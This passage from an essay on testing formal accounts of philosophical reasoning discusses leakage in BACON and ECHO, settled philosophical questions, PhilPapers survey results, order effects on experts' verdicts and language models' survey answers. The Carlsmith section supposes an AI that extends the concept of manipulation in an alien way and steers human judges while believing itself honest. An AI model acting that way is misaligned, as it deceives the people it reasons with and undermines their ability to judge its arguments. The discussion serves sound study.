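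Heeffer's other example is more damaging. Light bends when it passes from air into water, and the sine law says that the sine of the angle at which it arrives, divided by the sine of the angle at which it continues, is constant. One version of BACON found this ratio, but its programmers had told it to examine sines, so its table already contained them. In the table as Heeffer reproduces it, three of the sines are greater than 1, which is impossible for any angle. Langley and his colleagues nevertheless described the data as essentially what people had at the time.

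Heeffer looked up the data people did have. For centuries the main authority was a table by the ancient astronomer Ptolemy. For light entering water at 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees, it gives refracted angles of 8, 15.5, 22.5 and 29 degrees, and it continues to 50 degrees for light entering at 80. Each increase is half a degree smaller than the one before. The formula *r* = 0.825*i* − 0.0025*i*², where *i* is the angle of entry and *r* the refracted angle, fits all eight rows exactly, and it isn't the sine law. Heeffer argues that a version of BACON able to fit such curves should have found this formula. He thinks Ptolemy's figures are so regular because they were partly calculated, since ancient astronomers customarily built their tables from steadily shrinking steps.

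So the program succeeded on data that someone had prepared with the answer in mind, and it would probably have found a wrong law from the real historical data. A historical test in philosophy faces the same danger. The theories people held in 1930 or 1730 partly shaped the judgments they reported about cases, and a tester who tidies up those judgments may be supplying the answer.

### Choosing between oxygen and phlogiston

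Philosophers rarely look for formulas and more often choose between theories that each explain some of the facts. A program called ECHO makes this kind of choice between scientific theories. Paul Thagard (1989) based it on seven principles, set out in *Explanatory coherence*. Under these principles, a hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains, contradictory propositions conflict, and reports of observations have some credibility of their own. Explanations that need fewer hypotheses count for more.

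The user gives ECHO a list of propositions and states which report observations, which explain which, and which contradict each other. The program makes a network with one unit for each proposition, and each unit has a value between −1 (complete rejection) and 1 (complete acceptance). Linked units raise each other's values if their propositions cohere and lower them if their propositions conflict. The program keeps adjusting the values until they settle.

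Thagard tested his network ECHO on Lavoisier's case for oxygen against phlogiston, a substance that chemists had thought burning things give off, and on Darwin's case for evolution against creation. In both cases, ECHO accepted the theory that won. The rule "prefer the newer theory" would have given the same results, so these two successes alone are weak evidence for ECHO.

ECHO's result depends heavily on which observations the modeller thinks worth entering. Suppose, in an invented example, that a modeller enters one observation that both the oxygen and phlogiston theories explain and another that only the oxygen theory explains. ECHO then favours oxygen. If the modeller adds an observation that only phlogiston explains, the theories tie, and with a second such observation ECHO favours phlogiston. ECHO applies the same principles in all three cases, so the change in result comes from the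 modeller's choice of observations.

Schank and Ranney (1992), in *Assessing Explanatory Coherence*, measured how far such choices vary. They asked ten students to explain aloud where a pendulum's weight would go if the string broke at the end of its swing. Coders who didn't know how strongly the students believed each statement then encoded the transcripts for ECHO. On average, two coders of the same transcript agreed on only about 60% of the propositions. For the propositions they shared, the values ECHO computed from their two encodings had a correlation of 0.49. Schank and Ranney considered this acceptable, but noted that ECHO's values correlated more strongly with the students' own ratings, at 0.56. The encoded parts of the transcripts averaged around 600 words. A modern coder of the phlogiston dispute has whole books to choose from and knows how the dispute ended, and both could affect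 the encoding.

The phlogiston debate also ended less neatly than the test requires. In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Hasok Chang argues that neither empirical success, nor simplicity, nor a record of new predictions explains why chemists would all have gone over to Lavoisier in the 1780s. Lavoisier's theory had its own serious failures. He held that all acids contain oxygen, which is false of hydrochloric acid. He thought the heat of burning comes out of oxygen gas, but gunpowder burns without air. In 1784 Henry Cavendish wrote that phlogiston "explains all phenomena, at least as well as Mr. Lavoisier's" theory. Cavendish's own version treated hydrogen as water with phlogiston added and oxygen as water with phlogiston removed, and it could account for many of the experiments that people now cite against phlogiston. Chang argues that the sudden conversion didn't happen, and he lists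 24 figures who held out, sought a compromise or turned against Lavoisier later, including James Watt and Humphry Davy.

Suppose a tester sets the date at 1784 and the account returns "undecided". If Chang is right, this may be the answer a good reasoner should have given, but the tester would mark it wrong. An account that simply favored new theories would be marked correct. A later date reduces the problem, because the evidence for oxygen improved, but it also makes the question easier for every account.

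Mangan and Palmer (1989), in *New science for old*, raise a different objection. Scientific revolutions often change what counts as a good explanation. When physicists abandoned Aristotle, for example, they stopped accepting that a stone falls because it is seeking its natural place. ECHO's principles are not part of its network, so evidence cannot change them, and Mangan and Palmer conclude that ECHO doesn't model such revolutions at all. Philosophers change their standards too. An account with fixed standards might reproduce the outcome of a dispute by applying standards that only the winners held, and a test that checks only the outcome would miss this.

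### Setting many theories against many episodes

A larger project tried to avoid depending on a few famous cases. In the 1980s Larry Laudan, Arthur Donovan, Rachel Laudan and several others, including Thagard, complained that philosophers had proposed grand theories of how science changes without testing them properly. *Mudança científica*, the Portuguese version of their programme, restates the empirical claims of Thomas Kuhn, Imre Lakatos, Paul Feyerabend and Larry Laudan himself in plain language, arranged by author and by topic. Historians could then check a claim without first accepting its theory's vocabulary, and could compare rival theories side by side.

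*Testing Theories of Scientific Change* (Laudan, Laudan and Donovan 1988) introduced a set of historical case studies. The studies, collected in *Scrutinizing Science* (paperback edition 1992), tested claims about how science changes on episodes ranging from Galileo's support for Copernicus to Kekulé's theory of benzene. One case was polywater, a supposed new form of water that excited chemists in the 1960s and turned out to be ordinary water with impurities. A historical test needs failed theories like this one, because an account that approves every theory that ever looked promising would do well on a list of successes.

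James Cushing compared several groups of the project's claims with recent developments in theoretical physics and concluded that this kind of direct testing may be largely inconclusive. Another critic objected that nobody had specified how the plain-language claims related to the theories, so a theory might survive the failure of a claim taken from it. A formal account has an advantage here, because anyone can derive what it implies about a case. But testing whether an account of philosophical reasoning is normatively correct is harder than what the project did. The project asked whether theories describe how scientists behave, which can be checked against the historical record even if the scientists were mistaken. A test of normative correctness needs resolutions that are right as well as accepted.

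### How many settled questions philosophy has

*Scrutinizing Science* could draw on several centuries of physics and chemistry. Philosophy has been going for longer but has much less to offer. János Tőzsér (2023), in *The Failure of Philosophical Knowledge*, describes the whole stock of truths that philosophers more or less agree on, and thinks it painfully small. It contains:

- trifles, such as that nobody can know a false proposition;
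- conditional claims, such as that if names work in a certain way, then some necessary truths can be known only from experience;
- remarks on the strengths and difficulties of particular theories;
- distinctions, such as that between determinism and fatalism;
- and a few refutations, such as that it is false that all mental states are dispositions to behave in certain ways.

Tőzsér finds no positive, substantial thesis to add. A tester who looks for big questions with accepted answers will find mostly refutations, and the rule "reject every proposed theory" gets all of these right.

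Gettier's refutation of the old definition of knowledge is the usual example, but some philosophers reject even that. Brian Weatherson has argued that a simple and systematic theory of knowledge can be worth keeping even if it conflicts with a few intuitions, so the old definition may be true. Stephen Hetherington has argued that Smith does know that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket, although he could easily have failed to know it. They are in a small minority, but the case against them rests largely on the judgment that Smith doesn't know. Most philosophers agree that the old definition is false, but they haven't agreed on a replacement.

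The decline of logical positivism is harder to use, because it wasn't the resolution of a single question. In 1936 the philosopher A. J. Ayer proposed that a statement is factually meaningful if, together with some other premises, it implies an observation that those premises don't imply on their own. But any statement N passes this test, even nonsense. The premise "if N, then this paper is white" doesn't imply that the paper is white, but together with N it does. Ayer accepted the objection and produced a stricter version in 1946. In 1949 the logician Alonzo Church showed that, on modest assumptions, the new version still counts either a statement or its negation as meaningful, whatever the statement.

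These refutations are as firm as anything in philosophy, but they refute two particular formulas, not the larger claim that philosophy should give up questions no observation could bear on. Rudolf Carnap held that a criterion of meaning is a proposal for building a language of science. On that view, it doesn't matter that the criterion fails its own test, because a proposal isn't a statement of fact. So the tester can ask whether Ayer's formula excludes anything, which logic can settle, or whether the positivists were wrong about philosophy, which is a more open question.

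Philosophy also loses many of the questions that people learn to settle. Russell pointed this out in 1912, when astronomy had left philosophy and psychology was leaving. For example, in the seventeenth century William Molyneux asked whether a person born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would recognise them by sight on first gaining vision. In 2011 Richard Held and colleagues reported on five young people in India who had gained sight through surgery. At first they could hardly match what they saw to what they had just felt, though they improved within days. Philosophers still discuss whether this answers Molyneux's question, but they now argue about experiments.

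If Russell is right, any sample of settled questions is biased. A tester who excludes questions that have left philosophy has only the negative results on Tőzsér's list. If she includes those questions, her sample consists mostly of ones that somebody found a way to answer by measurement or proof, and an account could do well by recommending measurement and proof wherever possible. That is good advice, but it gives little help with the questions still in philosophy, which remain there because nobody has found a way to measure or prove the answer.

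### An answer key that changed

Philosophers can come to reject even an answer that has been accepted for two thousand years. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, each saying that all A are B, no A are B, some A are B, or some A are not B. Traditional logic, which descends from Aristotle, counts 24 forms of syllogism as valid, while modern logic counts 15.

The other nine depend on what "all" means. One example is "All hairy animals are mammals; all unicorns are hairy animals; so some unicorns are mammals." Traditional logicians took "all unicorns are hairy animals" to presuppose that there are unicorns, and on that reading the conclusion follows. In modern logic the sentence means only that if anything is a unicorn, it is a hairy animal, which is true if there are no unicorns. The conclusion still requires at least one unicorn, so the premises can be true and the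 conclusion false.

A tester in 1800 would have marked an account wrong on nine of the 24 traditional forms if it accepted only the 15 that modern logic accepts. The modern answers can also be disputed. Peter Strawson argued in the 1950s that a statement about all unicorns is neither true nor false if there are no unicorns, and on his view the traditional forms remain valid. Each count is correct for the meaning of "all" it assumes, so a tester has to know which meaning an account uses before marking it.

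Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, show how much the choice matters by marking language models against both keys. They were testing models rather than a formal account of reasoning, but the scoring problem is the same. They wrote 9,600 syllogisms covering the 24 forms, in English and Chinese. OpenAI's GPT-5 always accepted the 15 forms that are valid on both keys and rejected the other nine, so it scored 100% by the modern key and 62.5% by the traditional one. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had almost exactly the reverse scores. Its high traditional score doesn't show that it follows traditional logic, because all 24 forms are valid by that key and a model that always answers "valid" would get full marks. To distinguish following traditional logic from always answering "valid", the test would need some syllogisms that are invalid on both keys.

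### Leakage, and models that stop in 1913

Leakage means that the answer to a test question reaches the account through its design or its training data. BACON's prepared columns are one example. A modeller who knows that oxygen won may also leak the answer when encoding the dispute for ECHO. The account's rules can leak answers too. Anyone who designs an account of philosophical reasoning today has learned about Gettier's counterexamples to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, and might include a rule that checks whether a belief is true only by luck. The account would then reject the definition because its designer already knew the problem with it.

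This problem is serious for language models, because the modern internet text they are trained on includes Gettier's paper and many of the replies to it. Telling a model to reason like a philosopher of 1960 doesn't solve it. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a model to act as if its training had ended earlier doesn't reliably remove what it learned from later text, especially when that later knowledge is only indirectly relevant to the question. The model might never mention Gettier and still avoid the old definition of knowledge, because most of the text about knowledge it was trained on avoids it.

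Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text alone. Talkie, one of the largest, learned from English books, newspapers, patents and court decisions published before 1930. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a similar project for Polish, lists Ranke-4B, a set of models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and ChronoGPT, which has one model for every year from 1999 to 2024. ChronoGPT was designed to keep financial forecasting models from using information from after the forecast date. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a model of classical Chinese, contrasts such models with MonadGPT, a modern model given extra training on old text. MonadGPT has no real cutoff because it retains modern knowledge.

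Keeping later knowledge out takes some care. Talkie's developers avoided modern AI tools for reading scanned pages, because these can insert present-day facts into an old text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 54 billion tokens (words and word fragments). When they trained it to follow instructions, they restricted its answers to vocabulary found in historical documents. They also built a test of 2,344 historical events to check that the model has information about its own period but not about anything later. *Lüshi-1840* describes a similar check that measures, year by year, the probability the model assigns to annals compiled after its cutoff, and compares this with another model.

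Checks like these concern events and dates, but a philosophical version would be easy to set up. Ranke-4B's latest cutoff is 1946, before Gettier's paper and Russell's stopped clock example. A tester could give it the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, ask for a counterexample, and have people judge blind whether the replies work. A success would be impressive because the model couldn't have copied it from later discussions, but a failure would mean little because these models are small by current standards and were trained on much less text than modern ones. Either way, the trial would be evidence about a language model, not a formal account.

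The designer of a formal account could also use a language model to prepare the input. For the dispute over burning, a model trained only on texts from before the dispute ended could choose the facts to enter into ECHO, rather than a modern modeller. It would list the observations and their explanations from the writings of chemists of the time. Because its training data wouldn't include the outcome, this would remove the modeller's hindsight from the input, but not from the account's rules or the choice of questions.

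### Sixteen out of twenty

Suppose a tester collects 20 settled questions, each asking whether some theory is true, and philosophers accept the answer "no" for 13 of them. A rule that always answers "no" would score 13. If a formal account scores 16, it gets only three more questions right than that rule.

If the account were no better than the rule, with a 65% chance of getting each question right, it would still score 16 or more out of 20 about 12% of the time. Comparing the two question by question doesn't make the evidence any stronger. Suppose both are right on 11 questions, both are wrong on two, only the account is right on five, and only the rule is right on two. The account is then right on five of the seven questions where they differ, and a fair coin tossed seven times lands heads at least five times about 23% of the time.

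The account would also lose its lead if philosophers reversed two of the five accepted resolutions that only it got right. Each question has two possible answers, so reversing a resolution makes every right answer to that question wrong and every wrong answer right. The account's score would fall to 14 and the rule's would rise to 15.

Testing several accounts makes a high score by chance more likely. If ten research groups each test an account that is no better than the rule, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one scores 16 or more is about 70%. One group that revises its account ten times and reports the best score runs a similar risk, because the account may be overfitting to these 20 cases.

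The tester can easily fix part of this by asking half of the questions the other way round, so that the rule "always answer no" scores about 10. For example, instead of asking whether justified true belief is always knowledge, she can ask whether somebody could have a justified true belief without knowledge. But she would still have too few questions. With 100 questions and the same proportions, the account would correctly answer 25 of the 35 questions on which it and the rule differ, and guessing by coin flip would do that well less than 1% of the time. That would take five times as many settled questions, and Tőzsér's list suggests that she would have trouble finding even 20.

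## Agreement with expert verdicts after reflection

Philosophy may have too few settled questions to fill a test, but it has plenty of open ones on which well-informed people hold views. A tester can collect the verdicts of careful experts on a few dozen of these, run the account on the same questions and count how often the two agree. Because the answer key then consists of opinions, the tester has to decide whose opinions to collect, how long the experts should think before answering, and what to do when they disagree.

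### Rawls's competent judges

The political philosopher John Rawls worked out a version of this test for ethics in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He wanted principles for deciding between people's conflicting interests, and a way to show that the principles were reasonable. His method was to describe the people whose moral judgment deserves trust, pick out their most trustworthy judgments, and look for principles that lead to the same verdicts.

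Rawls called these people competent judges. A competent judge:

- has at least normal intelligence;
- knows what an average person knows about the world, and the facts of the case;
- is reasonable, which means following evidence, looking for reasons on both sides, being willing to reconsider and trying to allow for one's own biases;
- can imagine what each interest in the conflict means to the person who has it, and weigh it as carefully as if it were his own.

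Rawls's competent judges need not be philosophers. He also deliberately did not require them to accept any particular principle, because if he had defined them as people who accept his principles, their agreement would prove nothing. A tester would make the same mistake if she recruited only experts who already favored her account.

A competent judge's verdict counts as "considered" only under further conditions. He must have nothing to fear or gain from it. The case must be a real conflict of interests, preferably an ordinary one, and he must have looked into the facts and given everyone concerned a fair hearing. He must feel certain. Other competent judges must reach the same verdict on similar cases, both now and at other times. He must not have reached the verdict by consciously applying an ethical principle, because verdicts reached by applying a principle can't support it.

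These conditions exclude much of what philosophers argue from. They exclude the murderer at the door, for example, because Rawls admitted no hypothetical cases. If a third of competent judges decide one way, a third decide the other way and a third don't know, none of their verdicts is a considered judgment.

Rawls listed four tests for principles:

1. They reproduce the considered judgments of competent judges, case by case, over a wide range.
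2. Competent judges freely come to accept them after open discussion.
3. They resolve cases that now divide people, and new hard cases, in a way that nearly all competent judges find acceptable. Rawls's example of a divisive problem was punishment.
4. When a principle conflicts with some considered judgments, the judges decide on reflection that the judgments were wrong. For example, people often blame someone for his character, but many withdraw the blame when reminded of the rule that nobody should be condemned for traits he would have had even if he had chosen otherwise.

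The fourth test is harder to score than a count of agreements, in which every disagreement is a mark against the account. Rawls held that the experts may be the ones who are mistaken, and that we can find out by showing them the principle and seeing whether they keep their verdict. So the tester should collect the verdicts twice, before and after the experts see the account's reasoning. But a persuasive account will gain agreement in the second round whether or not it is right.

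R. M. Hare and Peter Singer accused Rawls of subjectivism, and Singer also accused him of relativism. O'Neil, in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure*, replied that Rawls relies only on judgments on which competent judges agree, and that objectivity in ethics or in science requires only a rational procedure for justifying principles. That defence works only where there is a consensus, and Rawls didn't survey anyone. He illustrated his principles of justice with the Inquisition, which the principles condemn because nobody had evidence that heretics increased the number of the damned. Few of his readers would have disagreed with that verdict. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, complains that the outcome was more doctrinaire than a method promising objectivity should have allowed.

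### How far philosophers agree

The best evidence on whether professional philosophers have a consensus comes from two surveys. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report the second, which they ran in late 2020. They invited 7,685 philosophers around the world, and 1,785 of them (23%) completed it. Everyone answered 40 main questions and at least 10 of a further 60. These are some of the results, counting people who accept an answer or lean toward it:

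| Question | Most popular answer | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world that we can know about? | Yes, 79.5% | Idealism, 6.6% |
| Is there a god? | No, 66.9% | Yes, 18.9% |
| Are there objective moral facts? | Yes, 62.1% | No, 26.1% |
| Is free will compatible with determinism? | Yes, 59.2% | No, and we have free will, 18.8% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes, 51.9% | No, 32.1% |
| Do abstract objects such as numbers exist? | No, 41.9% | Yes, 38.4% |
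| Which theory of right action is correct? | Virtue ethics, 37.0% | Deontology, 32.1% |
| How confident should Sleeping Beauty be in heads? | One third, 27.7% | One half, 18.6% |

More than half of those who answered the Sleeping Beauty question chose neither one-half nor one-third. Despite Gettier's counterexamples, 23.6% of respondents still accept or lean toward the view that knowledge is justified true belief, many more than one would expect from its few published defenders.

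By Rawls's standard, hardly any of these questions has a considered judgment to match. The respondents were also not a random sample. Specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were about one and a half times as common among them as in the target group, and women were underrepresented. Adjusting for field and gender changed only a few results by more than three points, though the share who think true contradictions are impossible fell by almost ten. About 80% of the respondents described themselves as analytic philosophers. Analytic philosophy is the broad tradition, dominant in English-speaking universities, that emphasises logic and explicit argument. The Point's *Where the Light Is Better* opens with the joke about the drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because he can see better there. The joke also applies to a tester who takes her questions from the survey, because Bourget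 and Chalmers chose questions that suit multiple choice and that at least half of the target group would recognise.

Bourget and Chalmers compared the results of the first survey, in 2009, with the 2020 answers from a similar set of 100 leading departments. They measured each answer's "swing", its gain or loss relative to the other answers to the same question. On a question with two answers, the swing is half the change in the gap between them. The largest swing was 7.5 points, against the view that "knows" has the same standards in every context. Non-classical logic gained 6.7 points. In these departments, the most popular view of aesthetic value changed from objective to subjective, and the most popular view of moral motivation changed from the view that moral beliefs motivate people by themselves to the view that they don't.

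In the full 2020 sample, though, the older answer is still ahead on both questions, by 43.5% to 40.6% and by 41.0% to 39.3%. An account that answers "objective" about aesthetic value therefore matches the more common view among philosophers worldwide but not the one at leading departments, so its score on that question depends on which experts the tester chooses.

Individual philosophers seem to change their minds less than the overall results for departments suggest. Among people who answered both surveys, most swings were under two points, and much of the movement in the departments came from younger philosophers replacing older ones. But a swing is a net figure, so it would be zero if a tenth of philosophers moved from physicalism to dualism and another tenth moved the other way.

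### Philosophers' verdicts depend on the order of the questions

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman studied the stability of verdicts over minutes instead of years. In the "Switch" case, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people, and you can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In "Push", the only way to save the five is to push a heavy man into its path. Most people accept diverting the boxcar and reject pushing the man, but those who see Push first are more likely to say that diverting the boxcar is just as bad.

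Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, gave such pairs of cases in different orders to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The order made about as much difference to the philosophers as to the others. Afterward the participants considered the Doctrine of Double Effect, which says that killing someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the death as a side effect. Many philosophers use it to explain the difference between Switch and Push. In a blog post, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel reports that 62% of the philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw Push first. When a second pair of cases shifted opinion in the same direction as the first, the figures were 70% and 28%. Among those with doctorates who specialised or claimed competence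 in ethics, they were 62% and 29%.

An account that endorses the doctrine agrees with most of the philosophers who saw the cases in one order and disagrees with most of those who saw them in the other.

In a follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested whether reflection reduces the order effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of each group to reflect carefully and to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long over the boxcar cases as the others, but order affected them just as much. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), Switch averaged 3.2 across all participants when it came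 first and 4.2 when it came second. Among the 99 philosophy professors specialising in ethics, 26% gave the two boxcar cases the same rating when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second.

Wording mattered even more. In one scenario, a disease threatens to kill 800 people. Program A will save 200 of them, while program B has a one in four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. Another version describes the same outcome of program A as 600 people dying. For scenarios of this type, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were worded as deaths, and 32% when they were worded as lives saved. Philosophers who claimed expertise on such wording effects did no better.

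Part of the earlier result did not replicate. The order of the cases made no significant difference to philosophers' endorsement of the Doctrine of Double Effect, which was 59% with Switch first and 62% with Switch second. However, only 66 of the philosophers had taken part under conditions close to those of the first study, too few for a proper comparison. So there is strong evidence that order shifts verdicts on cases, but only mixed evidence that it shifts philosophers' principles.

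Later work is also mixed. Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* reports a large preregistered experiment that tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five effects of this kind. In one case, a man can save five swimmers from a shark by making a noise, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Participants judged whether he should make the noise, "which will result in" the five being saved in one version and the fisherman being killed in the other. The wording changed laypeople's judgments but had no significant effect on philosophers'. Across all five effects, the wording shifted both groups' judgments. The shift was smaller for philosophers, but the difference between the groups could have been chance. In 2013, Tobia and two colleagues reported that philosophers judged an act differently depending on whether they or someone else performed it, but this effect probably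 doesn't exist. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that only experiments can show which biases philosophers escape.

The tester may have reason to discount some of these results. Fifteen seconds is too short to count as philosophical reflection, and Rawls would have excluded the boxcar cases because they are hypothetical. Some of the effects may not be errors either. The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the different choices sensible, although Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that experts on the puzzle should know the intended meaning. Commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, Jeremy Pierce objected that some philosophers think ethics should find principles to fit one's verdicts. Schwitzgebel replied that it matters whether those verdicts depend on something the philosophers themselves would reject as a reason, such as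 the order of the questions.

The tester can at least randomise the order of the questions, vary the wording and drop verdicts that change. But bias of this sort also appears outside trolley-like cases. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* (2011) found that personality differences were linked to differences in judgment even among people with verified expertise on free will, and reordering the questions won't remove that bias.

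### Three things an account could match

Suppose the tester has done all this and 100 careful experts still divide 60 to 40 in favour of "yes". She could compare the account with the majority view, with the distribution of views, or with what the experts would conclude after much longer reflection. Nobody observes the last of these. If, for example, ten years of uninterrupted thought would move 15 of the 60 to "no", the division would become 45 to 55.

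| Account | Majority view | Distribution | View after longer reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yes" | Matches | Misses | Misses |
| Answers "yes" in 60% of runs | Matches in 60% of runs | Matches | Matches in 40% of runs |
| Always answers "no" | Misses | Misses | Matches |

If 60% of experts answer "yes" to a question and 40% answer "no", an account that answers in the same proportions agrees with a randomly chosen expert only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), while one that always answers "yes" agrees 60% of the time. Over ten such questions, the first account would give the majority answer to all ten less than 1% of the time. Readers can't tell these accounts apart if a report gives only a single "agreement with experts" figure.

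Matching the distribution of expert verdicts is evidence that an account is descriptively correct, but a pollster could match it without holding any philosophical view. In 2009 PhilPapers, the online index of philosophy that hosts the surveys, ran a second questionnaire in which 727 people, most of them philosophers, predicted the results of the first. Even perfect predictions would not show that someone could reason well about philosophy. An account's confidence in an answer, such as 60%, is an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, not of how many experts accept it. That confidence could be 95% even when experts are split.

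If the aim is normative correctness, the natural target is the view experts would reach after longer reflection, but the tester has to estimate it. She might look at how the answers of people who took both surveys changed over eleven years. The largest change, 5.9 points, was toward not diverting the trolley, on a problem close to the one where question order matters so much. Nothing shows that this change was an improvement or that it will continue. Another commenter, Aaron Maltais, suggested telling philosophers about order effects and letting them revise their answers. Schwitzgebel thought this might make their answers more stable, or might make them cling harder to consistency, and that stable answers could still be wrong. To go further, the tester would have to say what kind of reflection improves views, which is already part of a formal account of philosophical reasoning. If she uses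 the account under test to predict what reflection would produce, she will only be comparing the account with itself.

### Language models and the survey answers

Language models' answers illustrate how the three targets differ, though they are evidence about the models and not about a formal account. *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, a forum post, reports five models' answers to the 40 main questions. Each model got the same prompt, which asked how it would answer if it had opinions. The newest, DeepSeek-R1, dates from January 2025, so all five are old by current standards.

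Excluding the question about philosophical methods, which had no single answer, leaves 39. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 each chose the most popular answer among philosophers on 30 of them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on 31. Based on the survey percentages, an average philosopher would do so on about 20 or 21. The models chose the most popular answer much more often than philosophers do, so as a group they represented the distribution of philosophers' views badly. For example, all four answered that moral beliefs motivate people by themselves, a view that 41.0% of philosophers accept and 39.3% reject. Four philosophers picked at random would all accept it about 3% of the time.

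All four models would divert the trolley, as 63.4% of philosophers would. Only GPT-4o would also push the man off the footbridge, which 22.0% of philosophers accept. The models disagreed with philosophers most sharply over the laws of nature. All four took laws to be mere descriptions of regular patterns, a view that 31.3% of philosophers accept, while 54.3% think there is more to a law than that.

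One prompt per model is not enough, since the same model may answer differently when the question is repeated or reworded. The survey results were also online for several years before the developers trained these models, so some of the agreement could come from leakage into the training data. Above all, a high score would not show how a model reached its answers, since it may have learned which views philosophers tend to favour without being able to defend any of them.

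### When the account disagrees with most philosophers

When an account departs from the majority view, the account might be wrong or the majority might be. On theories of right action, the tester can't avoid this problem by siding with the majority, because no theory has majority support. Virtue ethics leads with 37.0%, so if exactly one of the theories is correct, most philosophers are wrong.

The best argument for trusting majorities is statistical. If each of 101 philosophers has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. So the argument assumes that philosophers do better than chance, which is what an outsider wants to know, and that their errors are independent. The experiments on wording give a reason to doubt the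 second assumption, because one phrase moved hundreds of people in the same direction. Bourget and Chalmers observe that philosophers' views would be some guide to the truth if philosophy tends to converge on the truth, but that it isn't clear whether it does.

Newcomb's problem divides people who know each other's arguments. You can take a closed box, or both that box and an open one containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted you would take both. Two-boxers say the million is already there or not, so you should take both. One-boxers point out that people who take one box end up rich. Philosophers in the survey favour two boxes by 39.0% to 31.2%. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks why academic decision theorists and those on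 the forum disagree so much. Someone who thinks the incentives of academic philosophy are broken will see the vote as uninformative, but she then needs some reason to think her own community's incentives are better.

Whether a minority view could be correct is a separate question from whether it would be safe to act on it. In the survey, 54.2% of philosophers think that you would die if someone replaced your brain with a digital emulation, and 27.5% think that you would survive. The minority may well be right. But if you act on their view and they are wrong, you die, whereas if you refuse and they are right, you only miss an opportunity, and you can usually reconsider. So caution favours the majority view on emulation. On eating animals, caution goes against the most popular view, held by 48.0%, that eating meat is permissible. If the vegetarians are right, acting on that view does serious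 harm, and if they are wrong, you lose comparatively little by abstaining.

So a tester should not treat agreement with the majority as proof that an account is safe. But the disagreement does show that an account's confidence needs more support than its own reasoning provides, especially before anyone uses the account for a decision they can't undo.

### Carlsmith's defence of the human standard

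So far, agreement with people has been a stand-in for truth. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2026 for a goal that makes this agreement matter in itself. He wants AIs that do "human-like" philosophy, which he distinguishes from philosophy that is good or correct in some sense independent of people. The way humans develop their ideas may be a contingent fact about us that other reasoners need not share.

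Carlsmith's case starts from the view that philosophy is largely a matter of generalising beyond familiar examples. People learned the concept of manipulation by dealing with one another. An AI may be far better than any person at predicting and controlling how people respond, and the familiar examples don't settle which of its ways of changing someone's mind would be manipulative, so it has to extend the concept. If it does so in a consistent, intelligent but alien way, it could conclude that it is being perfectly honest while doing things that people would regard as manipulation after thinking it through. For this purpose, an account that extends concepts as careful people would does what its designers wanted, even if no deeper fact makes the human way right. Carlsmith also separates the capability to do this kind of philosophy from the disposition to do it, and a test that poses explicit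 questions measures mainly the capability.

One of his readers objected that training AIs on good examples of human philosophy could lock in the present gridlock. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, found strategies that humans hadn't, and the reader hoped for something similar in ethics. The same reader asked how to distinguish an AI with real philosophical ability from one that imitates human patterns very well. Both would give the same verdicts on questions that people have already answered, so agreement with those verdicts can't distinguish them. The objection is strong against a standard that copies today's opinions, but weaker against one based on what people would accept after longer reflection, since that can differ from anything they now believe.

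Manipulation is also a problem for the standard itself. Rawls's second and fourth tests depend on judges freely changing their minds when they consider a principle. If an AI can predict and steer their responses, the judges may endorse its conclusions whether or not its reasons were good. A tester who counts only their final verdicts won't notice this, so she would have to examine the arguments that persuaded them.

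## Agreement with experts on the quality of arguments

A tester can score an account on how well it judges arguments rather than on its conclusions. She gives it a short text defending some view and a critique of that text, then compares its rating of the critique with an expert's. Nobody has to know whether the view is true. The most developed version of this test uses LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset that Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They use it to score language models, but it could also score any formal account that can rate a critique.

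### Disagreeing about a view, agreeing about an objection

Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever produces the most good overall. Bob could object that our verdicts on trolley cases seem to depend on more than consequences, or that the theory breaks down if the amounts of good are infinite. Cooper and colleagues think that people who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree on much about the quality of these objections. Both are sensible if Alice hasn't already answered them. The trolley objection attacks something more central to her view, but it relies on intuitions. The infinity objection is easy to state in a form that is hard to fault, but it becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice says she is only talking about finite amounts of good. Cooper and colleagues therefore rate each critique against a particular text.

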